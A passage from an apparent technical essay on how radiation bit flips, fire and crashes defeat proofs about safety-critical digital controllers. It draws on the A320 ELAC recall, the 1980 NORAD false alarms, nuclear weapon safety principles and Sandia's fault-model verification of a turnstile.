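Dyer, Ryden and colleagues, in *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, collect measurements from four decades of flights. In a 1996 experiment by the aircraft maker Saab, four megabits of static memory had one upset every 200 flight hours. Four megabits is 4,194,304 bits, so the rate per bit was

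> 1 ÷ (200 × 4,194,304) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Suppose an aircraft computer has one megabyte of the same memory, or 8,388,608 bits, and flies 3,000 hours a year. The expected number of flips per year is

> 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 8,388,608 × 3,000 ≈ 30.

Any particular bit, such as the airlock's record of an authorization, would flip with a probability of about 3.6 in a million over the same year. If that one flip were enough to cause harm, the risk would be 3,600 times the one-in-a-billion limit that US rules set for a weapon's whole lifetime in normal environments. (Near the ground the rate is hundreds of times lower.)

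Requiring two bits to flip protects less than it would if the flips were independent, because one particle can flip two bits that are micrometers apart, a common-cause failure. In Saab's experiment, 2% of the upsets changed more than one bit. If the flips were independent, the chance of both in a year would be about 1.3 in a hundred billion. If the two bits are neighbors and one in a hundred particles that flip the first also flips the second, the chance is 3.6 in a hundred million, nearly 3,000 times as high.

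Rates also vary with the chip and the altitude. On the Boeing E-3 and the high-flying NASA ER-2, a set of 280 older memory chips, about 18 million bits in all, had more than one upset per flight. At the rate in Saab's experiment, that many bits would have had one upset every 46 hours. Williams cites tests that still found upsets in memory with features under 100 nanometers, even though shrinking the chip makes each bit a smaller target.

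Solar storms can multiply the rate for a few hours. Saab's figure corresponds to about 10 flips per gigabyte of memory per hour. Dyer and colleagues estimate that a minor storm, which occurs about once a year, causes 13 at cruising altitude. A repeat of the February 1956 storm, which they expect every 50 to 70 years, would cause 4,176 at cruising altitude and 2.7 at ground level.

European guidance on certifying aircraft electronics covers only the normal level of radiation, because airlines are expected to get some warning of solar storms and avoid the affected routes. Dyer and colleagues place the storm of November 11, 2025 between the second and third of the five levels on their scale. The international warning service issued no radiation advisory. In an analysis that relied on such warnings, premise E, about the environment, would have been false, and so would premise H.

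### How a flip gets around a correct proof

Suppose the airlock controller stores its state in two bits: 00 for Locked, 01 for Authorized, 10 for Opening and 11 for Open. Suppose also that its only record of an authorization is being in the Authorized state. The design has six moves between these states. Single-bit flips add eight more, because either bit can flip in each of the four states.

Four of the eight possible single-bit flips cause transitions that the design does not allow, such as Open to Authorized. The other four cause transitions that the design allows, but without the event that should trigger them. For example, a flip from 00 to 01 takes the controller from Locked to Authorized without any action by the crew. If the inner door is closed and the pressures are equal, the controller then follows its design and issues the open command.

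The flip breaks the inequality behind the proof of clause 2, *c* + *h* ≤ *a* (commands issued plus authorizations held never exceed authorizations given). All three numbers are zero before the flip, which changes *h* to 1 and leaves *a* at 0. The proof shows only that a move from a state where the inequality holds leads to another such state, so it doesn't cover what happens after the inequality fails.

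Some flips are harmless. If a flip takes the controller directly from Locked to Opening, the controller skips the step that issues the command, so the door stays shut and the controller returns to Locked when the attempt fails. The number of flips is therefore a poor measure of risk unless engineers also know which bits matter and when.

Flips can also occur in the program itself or in the processor's working storage. Many have no effect, because the processor never uses the damaged value. Williams distinguishes several outcomes for cases where the processor does use a corrupted instruction or address. The processor may reset, as it would after a momentary loss of power, and the airlock controller would start again in Locked. It may detect an invalid instruction or address and raise an exception, which runs a special routine. This routine can put the controller in a safe state if the designers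 enabled the detection and wrote the routine well. The processor may also halt, leaving the door as it was while other parts of the system continue to run.

In the fourth and most worrying outcome, the damaged instruction is a different valid one, and the processor carries it out. If the instruction that erases the airlock's authorization turned into one that wrote to another location, the door would open normally, but the authorization would remain. The controller could later use it to open the door again.

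Williams is most concerned about flips that take the program to the critical instructions too early. In a "jump-ahead" fault, the flip changes the address the processor will go to next. If the new address is valid, the processor continues from there with whatever values its registers hold. The airlock program could go straight to the instructions that open the outer door, without checking for an authorization, the inner door's position or the pressures. It might also reach them with the wrong register values and do something else. Williams considers it impractical to simulate every result, because the registers could hold so many combinations of values.

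A "wrong path" fault needs even less disruption. When a program compares two numbers, the processor records the result in a single bit, called a flag, and the next instruction uses the flag to choose a branch. Suppose the airlock is full of air and the outside is a vacuum. The comparison correctly sets the flag to show that the pressures are unequal, but a particle flips it before the processor reads it. The program then takes the branch for equal pressures and opens the door. The source code contains the check that clause 3 requires, and it would still be correct to prove that the check comes before the command.

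More checks in a row don't necessarily help, because if a single bit carries their combined result, a flip in that bit bypasses them all. Williams proposes command interleaving, which spreads the operation over several steps in hardware and software so that no single bit can start it.

### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, 22 people had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Investigators examined the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which control the aircraft's pitch and roll, according to preliminary text from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French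 accident investigation agency BEA, adds that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened as control passed from one ELAC to the other.

Four weeks later, after analyzing the event, Airbus (2025) announced that strong solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), said that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, which Airbus estimated would take three hours of work. The recall affected about 6,000 aircraft, according to the University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation*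 (2026). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of 2,007 U.S.-registered aircraft might need the change.

Regulators and investigators have been more cautious than Airbus about the cause. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the change mandatory on the day of the announcement. Its replacement order, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026), still calls an ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The NTSB's preliminary text does not mention radiation either. It uses the same phrase about the design of the ELAC's software and describes the investigation as ongoing.

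If radiation was responsible, it probably came from a cosmic ray from beyond the solar system rather than a solar storm. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather center STCE, found that no burst of solar protons was in progress in late October. It reports that most experts consider a cosmic ray more likely, and Dyer and colleagues also think one was the probable cause. The solar storm they measured came twelve days after the flight. *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, states that solar radiation was elevated at the time of the incident, but it offers no measurements to support this.

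Two experienced safety engineers have guessed at why changing the software might fix a radiation problem. Ladkin suggests that the new version may contain an action, absent from the older version, that depends on a condition sensitive to corrupted data. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that L104 added a function whose results the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did not keep spare copies of critical data. The alert gives these guesses some indirect support. It covered older A320s running L104 only if they had certain wingtips or a setting that reduces loads on the wing, which suggests that the weakness was in a particular function and not in the whole computer.

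Airbus would hardly have disrupted thousands of aircraft without good evidence that L104 was vulnerable. The evidence that a particle caused this pitch-down is much weaker. An upset leaves no damage for investigators to find, so they may never be able to confirm one. In 2008 a Qantas A330 twice dropped several hundred feet after a computer supplied false data. Dyer and colleagues consider radiation a probable factor there too, but after three years Australia's investigators concluded that there was too little evidence to decide.

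Whatever happened over the Gulf, Airbus found that the same hardware was vulnerable with one program and not with another. So *q*_H, the chance that the hardware premise fails in a way that matters, depends on the program as well as the chip. Upgrading a program can increase the risk from radiation even if every proof about the new version succeeds.

Ordinary flights are also evidence that good designs tolerate upsets. If each of 6,000 aircraft carried just four megabits of memory like Saab's and flew eight hours a day, the fleet would have about 240 upsets daily, yet passengers notice almost none of them.

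### The NORAD false alarms of June 1980

A failing chip can corrupt data without any radiation, as happened early on June 3, 1980. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and soon afterward many more. Screens at the Pentagon's command center showed different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines, although NORAD's satellites and radars showed no attack. The false warnings returned three days later.

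A Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980) and a General Accounting Office review (1981) trace the alarms to a failed chip in a NORAD communications computer. NORAD continuously tested its links to the other command posts by sending them messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failed chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The messages had no adequate error check, so the receiving computers displayed the altered numbers as a real warning.

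The digits 0 and 2 differ by a single bit in the usual binary codes. A parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of 1s in each digit's code even, would have exposed a change from one to the other if the sender had added it before the data reached the faulty chip. A test message that did not resemble an attack warning would also have helped.

A proof that NORAD's program always wrote zero when there was no attack could have been correct during both alarms, because the error arose after the program had written the number. People stopped the alarms from going further because the screens did not match each other or the sensor data.

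### What the standard protections miss

Error-correcting memory extends the idea of parity so that the memory can find the wrong bit and flip it back. A small version has four data bits and three check bits, in positions numbered 1 to 7. The check bits are in positions 1, 2 and 4, and each makes the number of 1s even in its own group:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
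- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position of the error. But if bits 3 and 6 flip together, the two changes cancel out in check 2, so only checks 1 and 4 fail. The memory then "corrects" bit 5, which was right, and now three bits are wrong. One more check bit, covering the whole word, lets the memory detect any double flip, though not repair it. Computer memory commonly uses eight check bits for every 64 data bits for this protection. Three flips in one word can still produce a false correction.

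The check bits also protect data only while it is in that memory. Daniels notes that they do not cover flips in the processor's registers and cache, where a wrong-path fault can begin. If the processor computes a wrong value and stores it, the memory adds check bits that match that value, so later checks will not detect the error.

Flips can also accumulate in data that the program rarely reads, until one word contains two. Scrubbing makes this less likely by regularly reading the whole memory and correcting single errors. In the one-megabyte example, the chance that separate particles hit the same word twice in a year of flying is about 0.4% without scrubbing. Hourly scrubbing reduces this to about 1.4 in a million.

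Scrubbing doesn't protect against a particle that flips two bits at once. At Saab's figure of 2%, the example computer would have about 0.6 such upsets a year, far more than the double errors that scrubbing prevents. Designers therefore place neighboring memory cells in different words, so that each word has only one error to correct. Scrubbing also can't repair a permanently faulty cell, and it doesn't reach the processor's internal registers. Flips there can cause a failure in combination even if each is harmless alone. Xue (2024), in *Evaluating Hardware Reliability in the Presence of Soft Errors*, found such pairs by model checking a small processor.

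Triple redundancy does cover the processor. Three channels perform the same calculation, and a voter takes the majority result. If each channel fails independently with a small probability *p*, the chance that at least two fail is about 3*p*². For *p* = 1 in 10,000, this is 3 in 100 million. The formula leaves out failures of the voter and failures with a shared cause, such as a common power supply or a design flaw in a program that all three channels run. The voter also protects only the results it compares, and Daniels suspects that this was the gap in the A320's new software.

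Software can apply the same principle to data. The landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. When a particle corrupted one copy, the program restored it from the others. The inverted copy helps detect faults that set a whole block of memory to 0 or to 1, because the copies then no longer match. A particle can still corrupt the value in the short time after the program compares the copies and before it uses the value, and a flip in the flag that records the comparison can send the program down the wrong branch.

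None of these methods stops latch-up, so equipment also needs a circuit that detects the excess current and quickly cuts the power. Dyer and colleagues know of at least three major pieces of aircraft equipment with latch-up problems, and mention latch-up as a possible cause of smoke in a cockpit. Chips made to resist radiation avoid many of these faults, but they are larger, slower and use more power, so airliners generally don't use them.

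## Fire, crash and lightning: when circuits stop behaving digitally

After a particle flips a bit, the airlock controller is still a working computer, but it holds a wrong value. Its two stored bits have only four possible states, so engineers can list all eight single-bit flips and follow each one through the design. Nobody can make such a list for a fire. Insulation chars, solder melts and runs, and wires that should stay apart come into contact. Some wires may carry a voltage that is neither a clear 0 nor a clear 1, and the circuit may gain connections that aren't in any diagram.

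### What keeps a circuit digital

Voltage varies continuously, but the transistors in a digital circuit push it toward one of two levels and hold it there. In the Sandia slides *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World*, Mayo (2017) calls these levels "attractors" and gives 0 and 5 volts as an example. So even after a particle strike, a memory cell settles at a valid 0 or 1, though it may be the wrong one. But the transistors can control the voltage this way only while they are intact and have power.

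Suppose a wire in the airlock carries 5 volts when the inner door is closed and 0 when it is open, and fire damage leaves it at 2.5. Lamport (1984) points out in *Buridan's Principle* that some circuits could read 2.5 volts as a 0 and others as a 1. The circuit that checks the inner door before opening the outer one might read "closed" while a display for the crew reads "open". The proof of clause 3 assumes that the inner door's position has one value at a time, the same for every part of the controller. A flipped bit satisfies this assumption because every part reads the same wrong value, but no state of the model matches hardware with a wire at 2.5 volts.

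Sandia National Laboratories' *Leveraging Formal Methods and Confronting Complexity for Digital System Reliability and Security* (2011) acknowledges that formal verification is "limited to the digital domain". The model of the logic is very accurate as long as the circuit behaves digitally and its inputs stay in their expected range. The slides name two cases that verification does not consider. An extreme environment can stop the circuit from behaving digitally, so premise H fails, or readings from the outside world can go beyond the range the designers assumed, so premise E fails.

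The omission arises because model checking and theorem proving need a definite list of states and transitions, and a half-melted circuit has none. To describe such a circuit, engineers would need continuous voltages and temperatures, and the shape and material of every part. Sandia researchers wrote in 2011 that they wanted to extend their methods to extreme environments, and later work adds some kinds of damage to the model as extra transitions.

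### Buridan's principle

Even an undamaged circuit can hang between 0 and 1. Lamport's general version of this problem, Buridan's principle, is that no device can be guaranteed to turn a continuous input into a discrete decision within a fixed time. The name comes from an old puzzle about a donkey that stands exactly between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either.

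The airlock controller makes such a decision when it judges whether two pressures are equal. Let *x* be the difference between the pressures, and let *V*ₜ(*x*) be the output voltage of the comparing circuit after *t* seconds. The output should be 5 volts, for "equal", when *x* is zero, and 0 volts when *x* is large. Physical devices respond continuously, so a tiny change in *x* makes only a tiny change in *V*ₜ(*x*). A continuous function that runs from 5 to 0 passes through every value in between. So however large *t* is, some pressure difference gives 2.5 volts at that time, and a small range of differences around it gives voltages too close to the middle to count clearly as "equal" or "not equal".

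Adding a second circuit to detect indecision doesn't solve the problem, because that circuit has to decide whether the first one is undecided. Random noise doesn't solve it either, because it can push one circuit into balance just as easily as it knocks another out of balance. The argument depends only on continuity, which Lamport regards as very likely for all physical systems but could not prove in general for quantum mechanics.

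In practice, engineers give the circuit time to settle. In a simple model of the circuit, any imbalance grows exponentially, and each time it doubles, the range of inputs that are still undecided halves. Thirty doublings shrink that range by a factor of about a billion. Modern computers allow enough time to make failures to settle much rarer than other failures. Lamport thinks some computers probably failed this way once or twice a week before designers understood the problem. Inside a computer, a clock prevents circuits from reading a bit while it is changing. The danger is at the computer's inputs, where signals arrive at arbitrary moments or a sensor reading must be converted to a number.

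Engineers can prove that some systems tolerate indecision in a circuit. Mayo gives the example of a thermostat that checks an object's temperature at regular intervals and applies a pulse of heat if it is below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30 degrees above the surroundings, a pulse adds 10 degrees, and the object loses 20% of its excess heat per interval. Within one degree of the threshold, the circuit may be undecided and deliver any fraction of a pulse. An object at 29 degrees that gets no heat cools to 23.2, and one at 31 degrees that gets a full pulse reaches 41. If the object starts between 23.2 and 41 degrees, it stays in that range whatever the undecided circuit does.

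The proof works because half a pulse is harmless whenever a full pulse and no pulse are both acceptable. Half a command to open an airlock, however, might leave the latch partly released, which none of the four clauses covers.

Buridan's principle limits what a digital safeguard can guarantee in a fire, though it doesn't explain why circuits fail there. Suppose a protective circuit senses heat and shuts the controller down. It must turn a continuous temperature into a yes or no before the fire destroys it. The chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially with time only while it has power and works as designed, so the engineers would have to know how long the fire will leave it working.

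### Guesses about accidents

In the 1950s and 1960s, American engineers had to predict what a weapon would do in a fire or a crash, and some of their predictions were guesses. According to *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998), they guessed that a fault to ground, an accidental connection that lets current escape, would disable the weapon, and that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Analysts used such guesses to fill large tables of probabilities. They also built elaborate computer models and fault trees, diagrams that combine the chances of individual failures into the chance of a detonation.

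Plummer and Greenwood, who worked at Sandia, call the lack of a technical basis for some of these assumptions a "fatal flaw". A fault to ground might not disable anything, and it could spread the damage and make the weapon less predictable. The engineers had relied on charred insulation and melted solder to keep the weapon safe in an accident, when they should have designed safety features for that purpose.

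Better mathematics, a larger fault tree or a faster computer would work out the consequences of analysts' guesses more precisely, but wouldn't correct the guesses. As a made-up example, suppose an accident causes harm only if a joint fails to break the circuit and a fault to ground fails to disable the system. If analysts guess one in a thousand for each and treat them as independent, the fault tree gives one in a million, the limit for accidents. If each really happens half the time, the same calculation gives one in four.

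Sandia's safety engineers eventually tested the guesses, and Weaver recounts that the results shocked them. In fires, circuit boards melted and shorted, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers filled a "burned board room" with damaged hardware to show Sandia's managers and visiting defense officials.

Better measurements could in principle have made the calculations reliable, and the laboratories now use detailed simulations that they check against physical tests. But the earlier analyses treated one kind of environment at a time. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, argues that engineers should assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can happen together, or one after another in the worst possible order. Even if each happens at most once and no two coincide, these four can occur in 64 different sequences, even ignoring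 differences in severity. In December 1964, a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. According to Wolfgang, this exposed the weapons to a combination of extreme cold and intense heat that their designers had not anticipated.

Officials had been much more confident than the evidence justified. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes an officer who told President Eisenhower in a 1958 briefing that the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero". In the mid-1970s, a formal review of the stockpile found that analysts could not even show how unsafe a weapon was in some accidents.

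### Goldsboro and accidents that resemble use

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it, as bombs do on a real mission. The breakup triggered arming steps in both bombs that normally required human action. According to a later memo by the Sandia engineer Parker Jones, which Weaver cites, one bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the accident damaged or activated three of them. The fourth, a simple switch set to "safe", prevented a detonation.

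On the other bomb, the impact turned the corresponding switch to "armed" but broke its contacts. The National Security Archive concludes that this bomb was not close to detonating. Still, the crash had moved its switch out of the safe position that protected the first bomb. Donnell's slides for the same 2011 paper list 25 cases between 1961 and 1981 in which switches of this general type operated by mistake, through malfunction or human error. Without the number of switches in service, these cases don't give a failure rate, but they show that the last protection at Goldsboro was far from certain to work.

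Sensors alone could not have solved the problem. Sandia Laboratories' *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972) notes that a motion sensor cannot clearly distinguish an intended drop from an accidental one. A proof would not have helped either, because logic required to proceed after detecting a fall could have met that requirement perfectly at Goldsboro.

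The airlock has a similar weakness. If a collision tears a hole in the lock, the pressure inside falls to match the pressure outside, just as it does before a planned exit. The pressure condition in clause 3 is then true whether or not anyone plans to go out.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia chose to design how the weapon would respond to accidents instead of predicting each one. The approach in the 1972 report was meant to make safety depend on less of the weapon and to reduce the need to define accidents precisely. It was organized around three principles, which Donnell defines in their modern form.

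Isolation means predictably separating the critical components from any energy that could set them off. Designers put these components behind a barrier. A perfect barrier would make the weapon safe but unusable, so the barrier needs a way through that opens only for authorized use.

Incompatibility means that this path opens only for energy or information that an accident will not duplicate. Plummer and Greenwood compare the device to a combination lock. Designers choose a pattern that expresses human intent and check that natural or accidental signals are extremely unlikely to reproduce it. Most of these locks allow only one attempt. Without that limit, a damaged wire making a thousand random attempts per second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, would open the lock after about 17 minutes on average.

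Inoperability deals with accidents that no barrier can survive. Designers choose a component the weapon needs to detonate and make sure it fails permanently before the barrier does. Wolfgang compares this to a fire sprinkler, in which a small tube has to melt long before the steel head does.

Donnell combines the principles in a single condition. Isolation must last until the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable.

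For fires, showing that the weak component fails before the barrier does not require an exact description of the accident. Suppose both are always at the same temperature *T*(*t*), and that the component fails at *θ*₁ and the barrier at a higher temperature *θ*₂. Temperature changes continuously, so it must pass *θ*₁ before reaching *θ*₂. The component therefore fails first whether the fire is fast, slow, or dies down and flares up again, provided that the component fails quickly once it reaches *θ*₁. This argument relies on continuity, the same property that rules out a guaranteed digital decision.

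The argument makes several claims about the digital logic unnecessary:

| Claim that a digital safeguard would need in a fire | Why the physical design does not need it |
|---|---|
| The processor still follows its program | The barrier blocks whatever the processor sends, unless it sends the right pattern |
| Memory still holds the correct authorization | A false record of an authorization does not contain the pattern |
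| Every wire carries a clear 0 or 1 | An in-between voltage does not open the barrier |
| Sensors still give correct readings | A false reading alone does not open the barrier |
| Analysts have listed every possible fault | The order of physical failures is the same across a whole class of fires |

Let *q*_P be the chance that the physical protections fail in a particular accident. If harm is impossible unless they fail, then

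> P(harm, given the accident) ≤ *q*_P,

even if the logic is certain to misbehave and *q*_H equals one. Controllers still have to work in normal environments, where proofs about their logic are most useful. But nobody has to prove anything about what a burning processor will do.

The airlock could have a similar protection. If the outer door opens inward, air at normal atmospheric pressure presses a door of one square meter shut with a force of about 100,000 newtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. A modest motor can't open the door against that force, whatever command the controller sends. The collision that empties the lock removes this protection, so the airlock would still need some equivalent of incompatibility to show that a person wants the door open.

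Weaver reports that in 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended the new approach, only half the weapons in the stockpile used it.

### Why safety devices stayed mechanical

Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998 that the devices that control the way through the barrier "have been and continue to be mechanical" because mechanical devices are predictable and deterministic. A digital controller is also deterministic as long as its hardware works, but safety in an accident depends on how a device behaves while it is being destroyed.

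*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) distinguishes active safety features from passive ones. An active feature, such as a car's airbag, has to do something to make the system safe, while a passive one, such as a wall, is already in its safe state and only has to stay there. Software that detects a fire and blocks a command is active because, unlike a solid obstacle, it needs power, working memory and a correct decision in time.

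Mechanical parts are also easier to test because engineers can interpolate between results, as they do with heat flow. A partly melted chip is even harder to predict than intact logic because small differences in damage could create entirely different connections.

But a mechanical design isn't enough by itself, since many of the switches that operated by mistake between 1961 and 1981 were mechanical too. The later devices were better because their designers planned how the devices would respond to damage and accidental signals.

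### The physical assumptions that remain

Real fires have hot spots, which can break the temperature argument's assumption that the weak component and the barrier heat up together. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that in the first generation of the new devices, the weak component was not always close to the part it was meant to protect, so local heating could defeat the protection before the weak component failed. Designers therefore try to put the two together, but space is limited, and a crash can pull a weapon apart.

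Donnell writes that every barrier lets some energy through, so designers must know how much of each kind the critical components can safely receive. They also depend on manufacturers to use the specified materials. Testing whether a finished component would fail as intended often destroys it, so engineers can test only samples.

A less severe accident can be more dangerous than a severe one. An intense fire may disable a weapon quickly, while a milder accident may damage some protections and leave the weapon able to work. Tests at the extremes can therefore miss the worst case. In his slides, Donnell asks whether there are "Black Swans lurking" among the environments that engineers think they understand.

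The assumption that subsystems fail independently is probably the hardest to support. Sandia still relies on it when it multiplies one-in-a-thousand failure chances for two subsystems to meet the one-in-a-million limit for accidents. If even one in a hundred of the accidents that defeat the first subsystem also defeats the second, the combined chance is one in 100,000, ten times the limit.

Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, defines two events as independent if learning about one gives no information about the other. Coin tosses provide enough data to check this, but nuclear weapon accidents don't, so engineers have to base the case for independence on differences in how the subsystems work and when they operate, and on what separates them physically. Looking for similar failures isn't enough, because a common cause can make parts fail in different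 ways. Brewer describes a lightning strike that shorts one part, burns a second, melts a third and moves a fourth into an unsafe state.

Even a long series of successful tests covers only one set of conditions (Brewer, 2018 slides). Sandia therefore "asserts" that a weapon meets the limits, on the basis of physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. A separate department with its own funding can challenge the assertion.

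So the approach, like a proof, does not produce a measured probability of one in a million. Its advantage is that it makes fewer assumptions, and they concern properties engineers can measure, such as melting points. The 1950s analysts' physical assumptions were about what damaged parts would happen to do.

### When more functions become digital

Adding software to a weapon does not necessarily weaken this argument. If the new functions stay outside the barrier and cannot produce the pattern that opens it, they can fail in any way during a fire without affecting *q*_P. More code may still increase the risk in normal environments, but proofs can reduce that kind of risk.

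The argument changes if the system stores the pattern, or enough information to compute it. A damaged processor that jumped to the wrong instruction could then send a valid signal that no person intended. Current designs avoid this by keeping the information out of the weapon until someone deliberately supplies it. To check a design, Brewer suggests that engineers imagine changing the enabling signal and ask which parts of the design they would have to change with it. Any such part may contain information that should come only from a person or from the weapon's actual flight.

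Two mechanical locks may also stop being independent if one processor, power supply or program operates both. Donnell's slides raise the possibility of combining safety, security and use control in one system whose parts communicate continuously and sense their location and any threats. Such a system might detect dangers that separate devices miss, but each connection would also be a possible path for a common-cause failure. A feature that has to detect a threat and respond is also active, so it needs working logic when the logic is least dependable.

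If designers rely on digital logic during an accident, they have to include its failures in the proof. Mayo adds that they must model the physical processes behind those failures, to check that the faults in the proof are consistent with what a fire or a crash does to the circuit.

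## Proofs that include hardware faults

Engineers can still prove properties of a controller whose hardware fails if they include the failures in the model. To do this, they write a fault model, which is a list of the hardware faults that can happen, with their number and timing, such as "at most one stored bit flips between two steps of the program." The proof then covers some out-of-nominal behavior, which is what digital logic does when its hardware or inputs leave the range assumed in design.

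### Faults as extra behavior

*Leveraging Abstraction to Establish Out-of-Nominal Safety Properties* (Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette, 2015), a paper from Sandia, presents a way to include hardware faults in proofs using ordinary verification tools. A fault lets a system do things that its designers did not intend. An unreliable logic gate may output 0 or 1 regardless of its inputs, and a broken sensor may report any value. Adding these possibilities to the model produces a larger set of behaviors that still contains all the normal ones. Logicians call such a set an over-approximation.

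Let N be the behaviors of the working system, F the behaviors of the real system when faults can occur, A the over-approximation in the model, and K everything that the critical safety requirement allows. The aim is to show that

> N ⊆ F ⊆ A ⊆ K,

where ⊆ means "is a subset of". A model checker can establish A ⊆ K. Only physics and experiments can support F ⊆ A, the claim that real faults cause nothing the model leaves out. If both hold, the system meets the safety requirement with or without a fault.

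The airlock controller with two state bits fails this test. Once the model includes single flips, the controller can move from Locked to Authorized without any action by the crew, and the checker would report that the door can open without authorization. Suppose the engineers switch to three bits, with 000 for Locked, 011 for Authorized, 101 for Opening and 110 for Open. Every valid code has an even number of 1s, so any single flip produces an invalid code. The controller responds to an invalid code by returning to Locked and dropping any authorization it holds. In the new model, the only effect of a flip in these bits is that the controller may return to Locked at any time.

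Clauses 1 to 3, the "never" clauses, still hold because falling back to Locked issues no command and can only reduce the number of authorizations held, which preserves *c* + *h* ≤ *a*. Clause 4, the "always" clause, fails because a flip in the Authorized state cancels the crew's authorization and the door stays shut. The proof also depends on the fault model. Two flips between checks can turn 000 into 011, which the controller would accept as an authorization, and the model does not include a flip in the flag that records a comparison of pressures.

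The rule for abnormal environments allows giving up clause 4 while keeping the others. Mayo explicitly states, as an assumption of the method, that the requirements that must hold during a fault are weaker than the normal ones, for example a subset of them. He does not work out requirements that apply only in an accident, such as inoperability, the principle that a weapon in a fire must fail permanently before its barrier does. A working weapon must not meet that requirement, so engineers can't derive it by weakening the normal specification.

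### The turnstile

Mayo and colleagues demonstrate the method on a turnstile controller with three yes-or-no variables: *L* (the turnstile is locked), *C* (someone has inserted a coin) and *P* (someone is pushing). The safety-critical combination is ¬*C* ∧ *L*, "no coin and locked", in which the turnstile has to stay locked. A simplified version shows what the method keeps and what it gives up:

| Situation | Working turnstile | Turnstile with faults |
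|---|---|---|
| Locked, no coin | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| Locked, coin | Unlocks | Unlocks or stays locked |
| Unlocked, push | Locks | Locks or stays unlocked |
| Unlocked, no push | Stays unlocked | Locks or stays unlocked |

The three variables have eight combinations of values. The working turnstile has one possible next lock position for each combination, so it has eight transitions. The model with faults includes 14 of the 16 conceivable transitions, excluding only the two in which a locked turnstile opens without a coin, one with a push and one without.

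Mayo and colleagues wrote a normal and an out-of-nominal model of a turnstile in TLA+, a specification language that Lamport created. The out-of-nominal model keeps the requirement that a locked turnstile never opens for someone who hasn't paid. It drops the requirements that a coin opens the turnstile and that the turnstile locks again after each person, so a paying passenger may be stuck outside, or one coin may let in many people. A model checker confirmed the safety properties of each model and showed that the normal model refines the out-of-nominal one.

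If a crowd enters a subway on one coin, the subway loses a few fares. The equivalent in the airlock would be several open commands on one authorization, which clause 2 forbids. So engineers have to decide which requirements are critical before they can prove that those requirements still hold when a fault occurs, and a wrong decision is a specification error.

An ordinary proof already protects against some hardware faults. The proof of clause 2 uses counts of authorizations and commands but not the pressures, so it holds even if both pressure sensors return random numbers. Model checkers often start with a crude model in which the omitted parts can do anything, and add detail only where the proof fails without it. Mayo points out that designers can treat the parts still omitted when the proof succeeds as parts that may break without violating the requirement. Clause 3 depends on the pressure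 readings, so its proof has no such protection against faults in the pressure sensors.

### Circuits in which errors fade or spread

The turnstile proof still needs a circuit that computes "no coin and locked" correctly. Mayo and colleagues built two versions of this circuit, each with 20 tiers of logic, and had a model checker try every single bit flip. One version gave the right output after any flip in the first 15 tiers. The other could fail even when the checker flipped bits only in the first tier.

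The difference lies in the wiring, which the same researchers had examined in a simpler experiment. In *Digital System Robustness via Design Constraints*, Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette (2015) generated random networks of 20 nodes and selected ones that correctly added any two one-bit numbers. Such a circuit is called a half-adder, and its result has two bits because 1 + 1 is 10 in binary. Each node holds a 0 or a 1, and at every step it computes a new value from the nodes wired to it. The researchers compared two of these circuits, one with an average of 1.5 inputs per node and the other with 2.5.

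Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues (2017) then gave every node a 1% chance of error at each update, which makes about four errors per 20-step run. In *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls*, they report an average of 0.10 wrong output bits for the sparsely wired circuit and 0.73 for the densely wired one. Guessing both output bits at random would give an average of 1, so the dense circuit had lost most of its ability to add.

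A rough calculation explains the gap. Each connection links one node's output to another's input, so on average a node feeds as many others as it has inputs. If each node computes a random function, a change in one input changes its output about half the time. One wrong bit then leads to about 0.75 wrong bits at the next step in the sparse circuit and 1.25 in the dense one. After ten steps, the error has shrunk to about 0.06 bits in the sparse circuit and grown to about nine in the dense one. The boundary between shrinking and growing errors is at two inputs per node.

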